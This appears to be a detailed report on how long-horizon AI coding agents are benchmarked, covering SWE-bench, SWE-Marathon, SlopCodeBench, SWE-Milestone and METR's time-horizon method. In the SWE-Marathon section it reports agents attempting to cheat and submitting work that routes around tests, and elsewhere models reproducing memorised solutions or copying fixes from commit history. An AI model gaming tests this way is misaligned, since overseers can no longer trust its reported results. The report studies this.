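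Grading also accounts for some of the drop. Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% means it did a good deal of correct work in tasks that count as failures. An agent that passes 26 of 27 checkpoints gets no credit under the stricter score, and a longer task has more places to make a mistake, whether or not its steps depend on each other.

Neither benchmark measures dependence directly. Yuan and colleagues required it when they selected tasks, and Jang and colleagues wrote it into the instructions for GPT-5.4, but neither team reports how long the chains of dependent steps are. The scores therefore support the claim that agents complete long tasks less often than short ones, but they don't show how much of the difference is due to dependence. To find out, researchers would have to keep the steps the same and vary only how they are connected. ChainWorld, which joins existing OSWorld tasks into longer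 runs, comes closer to that design.

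## How much work does one software benchmark task contain?

The size of a software task is easier to measure than that of most tasks, because anyone can count the lines of code in the finished fix. Many tasks in SWE-bench, the best-known software benchmark, need only a line or two of code. Newer benchmarks include whole projects that would take an expert a week or more, such as writing a C compiler.

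### How an issue becomes a task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a fault in a project reports it in an issue. Someone with a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from about 90,000 pull requests to twelve Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the fix, and kept only cases where at least one test failed without it and passed with it. This left 2,294 tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of them and published 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

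One Verified task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue reports that Django accepts usernames that end in a line break. The task goes like this:

1. The researchers restore Django's code to the commit (saved version) just before the fix.
2. The agent receives this code and the text of the issue, but not the tests.
3. It searches the code and finds two patterns that define a valid username. Both end in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break.
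4. In both patterns, it replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.
5. The harness saves the edit as a patch, a file that lists the changed lines.
6. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests from the original pull request, along with older tests that check whether everything else still works. The agent passes only if every test passes.

The original human fix, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces, changed the same two lines.

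The average fix in the full SWE-bench changes 32.8 lines in 1.7 files, but a few huge fixes pull up the average (the longest has 5,888 lines). Fixes in SWE-bench Verified tend to be shorter, averaging about 17 lines in the sample used for METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Of its 500 tasks, 161 need only one or two lines changed, according to *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025).

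The engineers who screened Verified also estimated how long each fix would take someone who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. They put about 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes and another 52% at 15 minutes to an hour. The estimates exclude those first few hours, which matter because the average project in SWE-bench has 438,000 lines of code, and much of an agent's work is finding the right place to edit.

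### The engineering around the fix

By the time the agent sees the Django issue, a user has already noticed the fault, traced it to the two patterns and written it up. The agent doesn't choose which of a project's open issues to work on, and if an issue is unclear, it can't ask the person who wrote it. It also doesn't have to satisfy a reviewer, prepare a release or deal with users if the change breaks their websites.

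To measure the effect of restoring review, METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all of them. After METR scaled the AI results by this figure to allow for reviewers' differing tastes, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the issue.

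The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current agents may do better. METR also points out that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after review comments. Those revisions are sequential work, since each round depends on the reviewer's comments on the previous one. SWE-bench includes neither the review nor the revisions.

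### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

The top score on Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on the benchmark, partly because some of the tests were faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the issue describes one fault but the tests check three. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model found hard. The flawed problems it found number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

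The other reason was that models had been trained on solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for the Django username task, including the line numbers, when OpenAI gave it only the task's number. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced details of fixes.

Scores have risen further since. Digital Applied's *SWE-bench in 2026* (2026) reports a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June. A model with that score fails only 25 tasks, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. The model may have remembered the solutions, or guessed from the surrounding code what the tests would check. In either case, the last few percentage points are a poor measure of engineering skill.

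### SWE-Bench Pro has larger fixes

Deng and colleagues built SWE-Bench Pro from 1,865 problems in 41 projects, some of which are private code bought from start-ups. They left out very small edits, and the average fix changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. They say a task may take a professional hours or days.

Larger changes leave more room for misunderstanding, so people added a list of requirements to each problem and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests expect. This should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`. It also means that people have already done much of the clarifying for the agent.

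A two-line fix can come at the end of a long investigation, so a larger patch doesn't necessarily require a longer chain of dependent steps. Deng and colleagues report only the size of the fixes.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement for Verified but withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. After an audit, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks broken. A review assisted by AI agents flagged 27.4%, and human engineers flagged 34.1%.

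Some tests reject correct solutions, as in Verified, which lowers scores, while others accept incomplete ones, which raises them. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of 100 random tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply one. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the project's commit history. It is therefore hard to tell whether 80.3% is too high or too low.

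In the standard version of SWE-Bench Pro, each task starts from a fresh copy of the project, but researchers have also run the tasks one after another without resets.

### Terminal-Bench checks the machine

In Terminal-Bench, the agent works at the command line of an isolated virtual computer. It might configure a system, train a small model or get existing research code to run. The grader tests the final state of the computer instead of applying a patch to a known project.

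*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 89 tasks in the second version contain an average of 228 lines of code but take an expert about 3.4 hours. In SWE-bench, the agent searches hundreds of thousands of lines to change a few dozen. The amount of code an agent starts with is therefore a poor guide to how much work it has to do.

Agents are usually much faster than experts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* that most runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0 end within 20 minutes. They also object to the benchmark's pass-or-fail grading, which gives no credit for partial progress.

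### Whole projects

Three newer benchmarks contain much larger tasks. Feng and colleagues built LongCLI-Bench from university assignments and real workflows. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier benchmark by the same team, and *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes projects such as rewriting a large program in another language.

| | LongCLI-Bench | Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Marathon |
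|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 | 77 | 20 |
| Expert time per task | Over 1,000 minutes on average | – | 40 to 400 hours |
| Agent time per task | 9 to 30 minutes on average, depending on the model | Up to 3 hours | Up to 2 to 10 hours, depending on the task |
| Best share of tasks solved | 16.7% (February 2026) | 48.1% (October 2026) | Under 30% (June 2026) |

The LongCLI-Bench score is the oldest, and newer models would probably do better. The score is also low partly because Feng and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex agent could already do most of the 958 assignments they had collected, and removed the easy ones.

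Claude Opus 4.6 was one of two models to score 16.7%, and it spent an average of 18 minutes on tasks that take an expert two working days. When people gave it a plan without any code, it solved 58.3% of the tasks in slightly less time. When it got up to three rounds with test feedback, it solved 55.0%. The agent could evidently do much of the work but often chose a bad approach or failed to notice its mistakes. The result with a plan may overstate its ability, because writing a good plan is part of solving the problem.

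### How partial rewards work

In the original Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, each of the 46 tasks has several subgoals. The grader gives subgoal $k$ a score $r_k$ between 0 and 1 and a weight $w_k$. The reward for the whole task is the weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In one task, the agent must get the design of a small processor, called Ibex, ready for manufacture. The chip has to run fast enough, obey the manufacturer's layout rules and match its circuit diagram. It also has to stay within limits on area and power. Suppose these are five subgoals of equal weight. An agent that meets the first three, misses the area limit and gets half marks for power earns

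$$R = \frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5}{5} = 0.7$$

The benchmark counts a task as solved if $R$ is at least 0.95, so this run fails, but the reward shows that the agent met most of the requirements.

The five requirements also affect each other. Larger components can make a chip faster, but they take up more space and use more power. An agent that fixes the speed last may therefore break a limit it had already met, which the final reward would not show.

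In 782 runs by 17 models, agents solved the task 6.4% of the time and scored almost nothing ($R$ below 0.05) 30.8% of the time. The other 62.8% of runs fell in between. Kimi K2.6, for example, solved no tasks but scored between 0.75 and 0.95 on five of them. The best model, Grok 4.5, solved 28.3% of the tasks. Of the unsuccessful runs, 79% ended at the 90-minute limit with the agent still working.

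A partial reward doesn't measure how much work remains. The designers choose the subgoals and their weights, and the last subgoal may take longer than all the others together.

### What three-hour runs add

The October version doubles the time limit, repairs faulty tasks and adds 31 new ones. In 30 of the new tasks, the agent sees examples of what a program does and must write a program that behaves the same way in cases it hasn't seen. Runs on these 30 tasks averaged 0.221 under pass-or-fail grading and 0.653 with partial rewards.

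GPT-6 Astra's 48.1% comes mostly from these new tasks. It solved 24 of the 30, but only 13 of the other 47, which are nearly all from the original benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 of those 47, compared with 7 of the original 46 under the shorter time limit. The extra time probably helped, and the repairs may have helped too.

Li and colleagues also ran the grader every 30 minutes, which shows when an agent gains or loses progress. Across all models, 42% of the solved tasks were solved after the first hour. GPT-6 Astra, however, solved nearly all of its tasks within the first hour, so its remaining failures had little to do with the three-hour limit. In 65 runs, the final reward was more than 0.05 below an earlier checkpoint. Most of these runs were on games and puzzles, where a bad move can undo earlier progress.

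The harness gives agents help that they might not get at work. When an agent says it has finished, the harness checks the result and makes the agent continue if the result is wrong. In its unsolved runs, GPT-6 Astra declared itself finished 24 times on average. An employer without such a checker would have received faulty work the first time.

### SWE-Marathon

The projects in SWE-Marathon include writing a C compiler and rewriting Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, in the programming language Rust. The Kubernetes project has about 3,600 tests. For a workplace chat service modelled on Slack, the grader runs 143 tests, including some that crash parts of the service. A second AI agent then tries out the interface. The final score is the lower of the two results, so a service that passes the tests still fails if its interface is broken.

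Runs average 27.2 million tokens, which overstates the amount of work. A few very large runs raise the average, and the median is 7.6 million. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens, and most of the rest is history that the harness resends at every step. Token use also varies by harness. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in one harness and 4.8 million in another.

When a run's history outgrows the context window, some harnesses use compaction, which replaces older history with a summary. In one harness, none of the 71 graded runs with compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of those without it. The summaries may have lost something important, but harder tasks also produce longer runs, so compaction may not have caused the failures. Some agents clearly got stuck, including one that made the same tool call 877 times in a row.

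Long runs also give agents time to look for shortcuts. Desai and colleagues found attempts to cheat in 13.8% of the 1,300 runs, and in 10.2% the agent submitted work that contained a way around the tests. None of the cheats they identified earned a passing score, but their audit could have missed cheats that left no trace.

The scores of under 30% predate GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Mercor (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a mean pass rate of 74% in August on a twelve-task extension, which involves building products such as an online shop or a calendar. These tasks differ from the original twenty, so the difference in scores doesn't measure progress on the originals. Time limits are also still growing, and Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists a benchmark that allows 20 hours per task.

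Even the largest of these projects ends when the agent hands it in. An agent that rewrites Kubernetes never has to add a feature to its version a month later, or find out which of its early decisions made that difficult. Only benchmarks built from sequences of dependent code changes test how well an agent can build on its own earlier code.

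## Do software benchmarks test agents on code they changed earlier?

A SWE-bench task starts from code that people wrote and ends when the tests pass. A patch that works but makes the next change harder doesn't lower the agent's score, because the task doesn't include a next change. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-CI* that a brittle, hard-coded fix and a clean, extensible one can pass the same tests. The difference appears only when somebody has to change the code again. Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore require agents to extend their own earlier work.

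### How a shortcut becomes expensive

Suppose an online shop asks for three changes, one after another:

1. Charge £5 for delivery.
2. Let customers cancel an order and get a full refund, including delivery.
3. Charge £9 to deliver parcels over 2 kg, and keep £5 for the rest.

For the first change, agent A types the number 5 as the delivery charge in the code for the basket, the invoice and the confirmation email. Agent B writes a function that returns an order's delivery charge and uses it in all three places. Both pass a test that expects a £20 order to cost £25. For the refunds, A types 5 in a fourth place, B uses its function again, and both pass again.

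For the third change, B makes one edit, inside the function. A has to pick out the four relevant 5s from any others in the code and replace each with a rule about weight. If it misses the one in the refund code, a customer who pays £9 for delivery of a heavy parcel and then cancels gets only £5 back.

An issue-based benchmark that included only the first change would give agents A and B the same score. It could include the third change as a separate task, but both agents would then start from the project's real code, which doesn't contain A's shortcut.

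### SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints, 196 in total. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint and extends it at each later one. In one problem, the program searches source code. The first version needs to handle only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that designs every part of the first version around Python has a lot to rewrite later.

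The agent starts each checkpoint with only the working folder from the previous one, without the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its past decisions from the code. The agent chooses how to structure the program, and hidden tests check only what the program does. The strict score also counts every test from earlier checkpoints, so if the agent makes a mistake at the second checkpoint and never fixes it, it fails all the later ones. Orlanski and colleagues also report an isolated score, which leaves out the old tests, and a core score, which covers only the main functions in the new specification.

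GPT-5.5 had the best strict score of the 15 models, at 14.8% of checkpoints, and an isolated score of 28.1%. No model completed a whole problem. Across the models, the core score fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. It was 2.5 times the isolated score at the start and 5.4 times at the end, which implies that the isolated score fell from about 26% to 7%. The 26% is low given that the first checkpoint has no earlier code to cause problems, so much of the benchmark's difficulty comes from hidden edge cases, and later checkpoints may simply have harder ones.

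Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code changed. Their "erosion" score is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,C(f)>10} m(f)}{\sum_f m(f)}, \qquad m(f) = C(f)\sqrt{L(f)}$$

Here $C(f)$ is the number of independent paths through function $f$, which grows with each "if" or loop, and $L(f)$ is the number of lines in $f$. A 100-line function with 20 paths has $m = 200$. If the rest of the program is two 16-line functions with five paths each, each of those has $m = 20$, and erosion is $200/240 = 0.83$.

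Erosion increased in 77% of runs. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints because the agent repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. Agents' programs had an average erosion score of 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 Python projects from GitHub. Even hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars averaged 0.33.

The data give little support for the idea that messy code causes the later failures. The correlation between erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018, practically zero. The number of lines of code predicted failure slightly better, at −0.212. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to write cleaner code, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. For now, erosion is better evidence of how agents write code than of whether their next change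 will work, though eight checkpoints may be too few for untidy code to do much harm.

### Chains of changes to real projects

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first published as EvoClaw, tests agents on code they changed earlier. It divides the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development, with 9 to 23 per project. The agent starts from code written by humans, and its changes stay in place as it works through a project's milestones. Each new milestone unlocks once the agent has submitted its prerequisites.

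The score combines recall $R$, the share of the required new tests that pass, with precision $P$, which falls when old tests break:

$$R = \frac{\text{fixed}}{\text{required}}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{fixed} + 1}{\text{fixed} + \text{broken} + 1}, \qquad \text{Score} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 50 old ones (fewer than 1%) has perfect recall but a precision of 18/68, which gives it a score of 0.42.

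The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.03%. No model fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones, and most of the completed ones came early in a project. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate as a project went on. Precision levelled off because regressions built up faster than the agents repaired them.

*SWE-Chain* (2026) asks agents to upgrade Python packages through successive official releases. It has 12 chains of 10 to 17 upgrades, 155 in all. Each upgrade starts a new conversation but keeps the agent's code from the previous upgrade. An old test counts as a regression if it passed on the agent's previous version and fails on its new one, so each break counts only at the upgrade that caused it. Of nine combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code did best, passing 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour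 with a precision of 80.6%. The nine combinations averaged 44.8% and 65.4%.

The number of regressions also depends on how well the instructions explain what must stay the same. On one chain, Opus 4.7's precision was 7.8% when the specification only stated the problems to solve, and 88.1% when it also described the expected behaviour and the limits of each change. The share of new tests passed rose only slightly, from 62.6% to 66.1%.

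In SWE-CI, the agent works towards a fixed target, a version of the project that is on average 233 days newer. Each of the 100 tasks has up to 20 rounds. In every round, an "architect" agent looks at the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements, which a "programmer" agent then implements. Chen and colleagues ran 20 models and gave later rounds more weight in the score. Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before, and only two Claude Opus models did so on more than half.

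### The price of building on one's own code

When agents build on their own code, their later tasks differ. In the shop example, the third change takes agent B one edit and agent A four, so their scores on it partly reflect their earlier work. In SWE-CI, the instructions differ too, because the architect writes them based on what each agent's code still lacks.

A late failure may also come from an early error. Deng and colleagues note that one mistake can make tests fail at dozens of later milestones. The 98 milestones therefore provide less evidence than 98 separate tasks would. Repeating the runs to compensate is expensive, since a single SWE-Chain chain cost about $150 with Opus 4.7.

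Working code can also fail tests taken from the real project because a function's name differs from the one used in the tests. This happens with some tests in SWE-bench Verified. SlopCodeBench avoids this problem by testing only the code's outward behaviour.

The most thorough remedy is to restore a reference solution before each stage, so that every agent faces the same task and an early error can't affect a later score. But this also removes agent A's four 5s, and the benchmark goes back to measuring separate tasks. Restored code is most useful as a control, with the same agent attempting each stage once from its own code and once from the reference. As a compromise, Froger and colleagues restore the code before each issue but keep the conversation, which allows a fair comparison but leaves out the effects of earlier patches.

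Other remedies keep the agent's code and change the scoring. SlopCodeBench's isolated score excludes old tests, but the new tests still run on a program that may contain old mistakes. SWE-Chain counts regressions in a way that doesn't attribute an earlier break to a later upgrade. However, this favours agents that have built less, since they have fewer working features to break.

A benchmark can also help the agent recover from errors. When SWE-Chain's hidden tests hit errors such as a missing function, the agent gets a report and one chance to repair its code. This raised average precision from 54.0% to 65.4%. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) describes a stricter check for conversations of eight turns. The check runs the tests from earlier turns on each new piece of code and, if one fails, allows a retry from the last version that passed. Both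 methods stop some errors from spreading, but a programmer can give an agent the same help only if good tests already exist.

### Is it the sequence or the size?

Large changes are hard even when the agent starts from human-written code. *SWE-EVO*, by Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), has 48 tasks, each of which asks for all the changes in one release of a Python project. Every task starts from human-written code, although Froger and colleagues class *SWE-EVO* with benchmarks in which agents build on their own earlier work. The average solution edits 610 lines in 21 files. GPT-5.2 solved 22.92% of these tasks, compared with 72.80% of those in SWE-bench Verified. A low score on release-sized changes therefore does not, on its own, show that the agent's earlier work made the task harder.

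SWE-Milestone provides the best evidence that agents do worse when they build on their own earlier code. Scores were above 80% when Deng and colleagues gave agents each milestone separately, starting from the project's real code at that point, and dropped to 38% when agents built on their own code. The real code also grows from milestone to milestone, so the size of the codebase can't explain most of the drop. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% starting from the real code and 21.1% building on its own.

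Two other differences could account for part of this gap. In the continuous runs, agents had a long working history that had to be compacted from time to time. The projects are also public, so their histories may be in the models' training data. That would probably help more when the code an agent is given matches that data.

Other benchmarks with the same control also suggest that agents do worse when they build on their own earlier work. In *MT-Web2Code* (2026), agents make a series of about equally difficult edits to web pages. Models did about equally well at every turn when they started from a correct page, but got steadily worse when they started from their own. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) reports that 57.0% of failures in its continuing projects, and over 80% in later rounds, were in rounds that were solvable from a reference version. The remaining failures suggest that some rounds were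 too hard whatever code the agent started from.

The effect of a program's size is also hard to separate completely from the effect of building it through a sequence of changes, because agents make their own programs larger than necessary. Both contribute when a bloated program becomes difficult to change.

### Do newer models decline less?

Newer models score higher on benchmarks that involve changing existing projects. Chen and colleagues found that every provider's newer models did better on SWE-CI than its older ones. On SWE-Milestone, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 25.85% and Opus 4.6 scored 36.29% in the same harness. On SWE-Chain, precision rose from 64.9% with Opus 4.6 to 80.6% with Opus 4.7, though the newer model also used a higher reasoning setting.

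SlopCodeBench scores have changed little. On Snorkel AI's current leaderboard, *Software Engineering*, GPT-6 Astra passed 32 of the 196 checkpoints, a strict score of 16.33%. GPT-5.5 passed 28 on an earlier version. GPT-6 Astra's code was also no less eroded, with an erosion score of 0.559 compared with 0.494 for GPT-5.5.

None of these totals shows whether the decline has narrowed, because a model that improves equally at every stage will score higher and still decline just as much. The gap between an agent's results on its own code and on reference code would show this, but SWE-Milestone's comparison covers only models up to early 2026. Researchers could compare newer models using *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark from November. It has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 dependent steps, some of which take an agent hours. Agents build on their own code throughout, but every step also has a reference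 solution, so researchers could start current models from either the agent's code or the reference code.

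## Does human completion time measure long-horizon ability?

Steps, lines of code and successive releases all describe the length of a task, but they can't be converted into one another. METR measures length by the time a skilled person needs, which works for any task a person can finish. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains this choice by observing that agents seemed to fail more often at stringing many steps together than from lacking the skills for single steps. If that is right, an agent's time horizon should be a good indicator of its ability to do sustained work. But a task can also take a person a long time for reasons other than the number of steps.

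### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from a second's work to more than 20 hours. The method has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.
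2. The agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and starts afresh each time. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's tasks typically had about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

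METR gives the curve in a March 2026 analysis of its own modelling choices:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the predicted success rate on tasks that take a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. The horizon for any other success rate $q$ is

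$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 are close to $h$ = 12 hours and $\beta$ = 0.6. With these rounded values, $0.6 \times (\ln 12 - \ln 1)$ is 1.49 for a one-hour task, so the predicted success rate is $1/(1 + e^{-1.49})$, or 82%. For a 40-hour task it is 33%. The 80% horizon is $12 \times (1/4)^{1/0.6}$ hours, or about 71 minutes.

The same agent therefore has a horizon of 12 hours or 71 minutes, depending on how reliable it has to be. The 33% figure is entirely extrapolated, because METR had no task longer than 30 hours at the time.

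### What a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean

METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A 12-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours.

An agent with a two-hour horizon can pass some two-hour tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having an even chance on each. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always passed about a third of them and always failed another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest.

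The horizon also doesn't measure how much of a job an agent can take over. It applies to METR's mix of tasks, and horizons for other kinds of work can be very different. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. Even within software, some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth handing over. METR can't measure horizons at that level, because a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost all of them free of errors, and the whole suite has 228.

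METR timed people who were new to each task, so its figures probably overstate how long a task takes an expert who already knows the code from their usual job. The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, leave out the time needed to learn the code, so a one-hour task there and a one-hour task in METR's suite involve different amounts of work.

### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026 most of the suite had become too easy for agents. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, doubled the number of longer tasks, but the human completion time for nearly all of them is an estimate.

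| | Version 1.0 (March 2025) | Version 1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5's 50% horizon | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the two versions, although the model had not changed. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and in small part to a change in testing software.

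Opus 4.6 followed within weeks, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. When an agent passes most of the long tasks, its few failures give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate drops to half. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

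For models near the top of the suite's range, better results can lower the estimated 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made its fitted curve shallower, so the curve crossed 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

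### The November 2026 update

METR released longer tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds tasks with estimated human completion times far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks.

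Estimates are hard to avoid for tasks this long. Four people attempting one 40-hour task would need 160 hours of skilled work, and some of them would probably fail. But about one in five of the old suite's estimates was off by a factor of more than four. If an expert guessed 40 hours and was off by a factor of four, the true time would be 10 hours or 160.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in *The Information*, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It names only one model, GPT-6 Astra. A working week is longer than any task in version 1.1, so that suite could not have supported this result. Horizons are still doubling, now about every 3.6 months, compared with 4.3 months (131 days) for models since 2023 in version 1.1 and about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

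The update also includes tasks that no program can grade, and the models did worse on them. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did less well than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects this to training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results and works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and maths. It is harder to use for choices such as which research direction to pursue, where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm.

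These results concern judgement more than length, since an argument can be scored in a few steps. They matter for long work because it requires many judgements. Agent A in the online shop got no warning when it typed the delivery charge into three places, and the mistake caused problems only two changes later. A model that has learned mainly from quick checks may be poor at avoiding such mistakes, but neither judgement task tests that directly.

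Earlier results from METR are consistent with this. In the original study, agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and in a follow-up they did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Some critics think the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work is very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those from Google's. However, the METR-style figures were not measured by METR but extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. These ratios could therefore reflect errors in the extrapolation as well as the messiness of real work. Naam also discusses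 the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would shorten the real-world horizon without showing any weakness in the agent.

### Are all hours equally hard?

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both multiply the horizon by ten. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether they are the same size for an AI. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve $f$, shared by all the models:

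$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a model's ability, and the data determine the shape of $f$. They fitted this and a more elaborate version to results from 26 models on the 228 tasks. Both versions predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all twelve measures.

The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 25-minute task was therefore barely harder for these models than a 3-minute one, and the first tenfold rise was much easier than the second. This mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

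Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the researchers' own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of the models' ability on these tasks, even where the label in hours is misleading. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size.

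The result also matters for METR's newer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could stop rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours, with the curve turning flat or steep again. If it is flat between one week and one month, a model could quadruple its horizon by improving only slightly.

Outside METR's suite, human time is sometimes a poor guide to difficulty. METR found that the two were only weakly related for questions about videos. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with success.

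The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. In noisy data the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated. Correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

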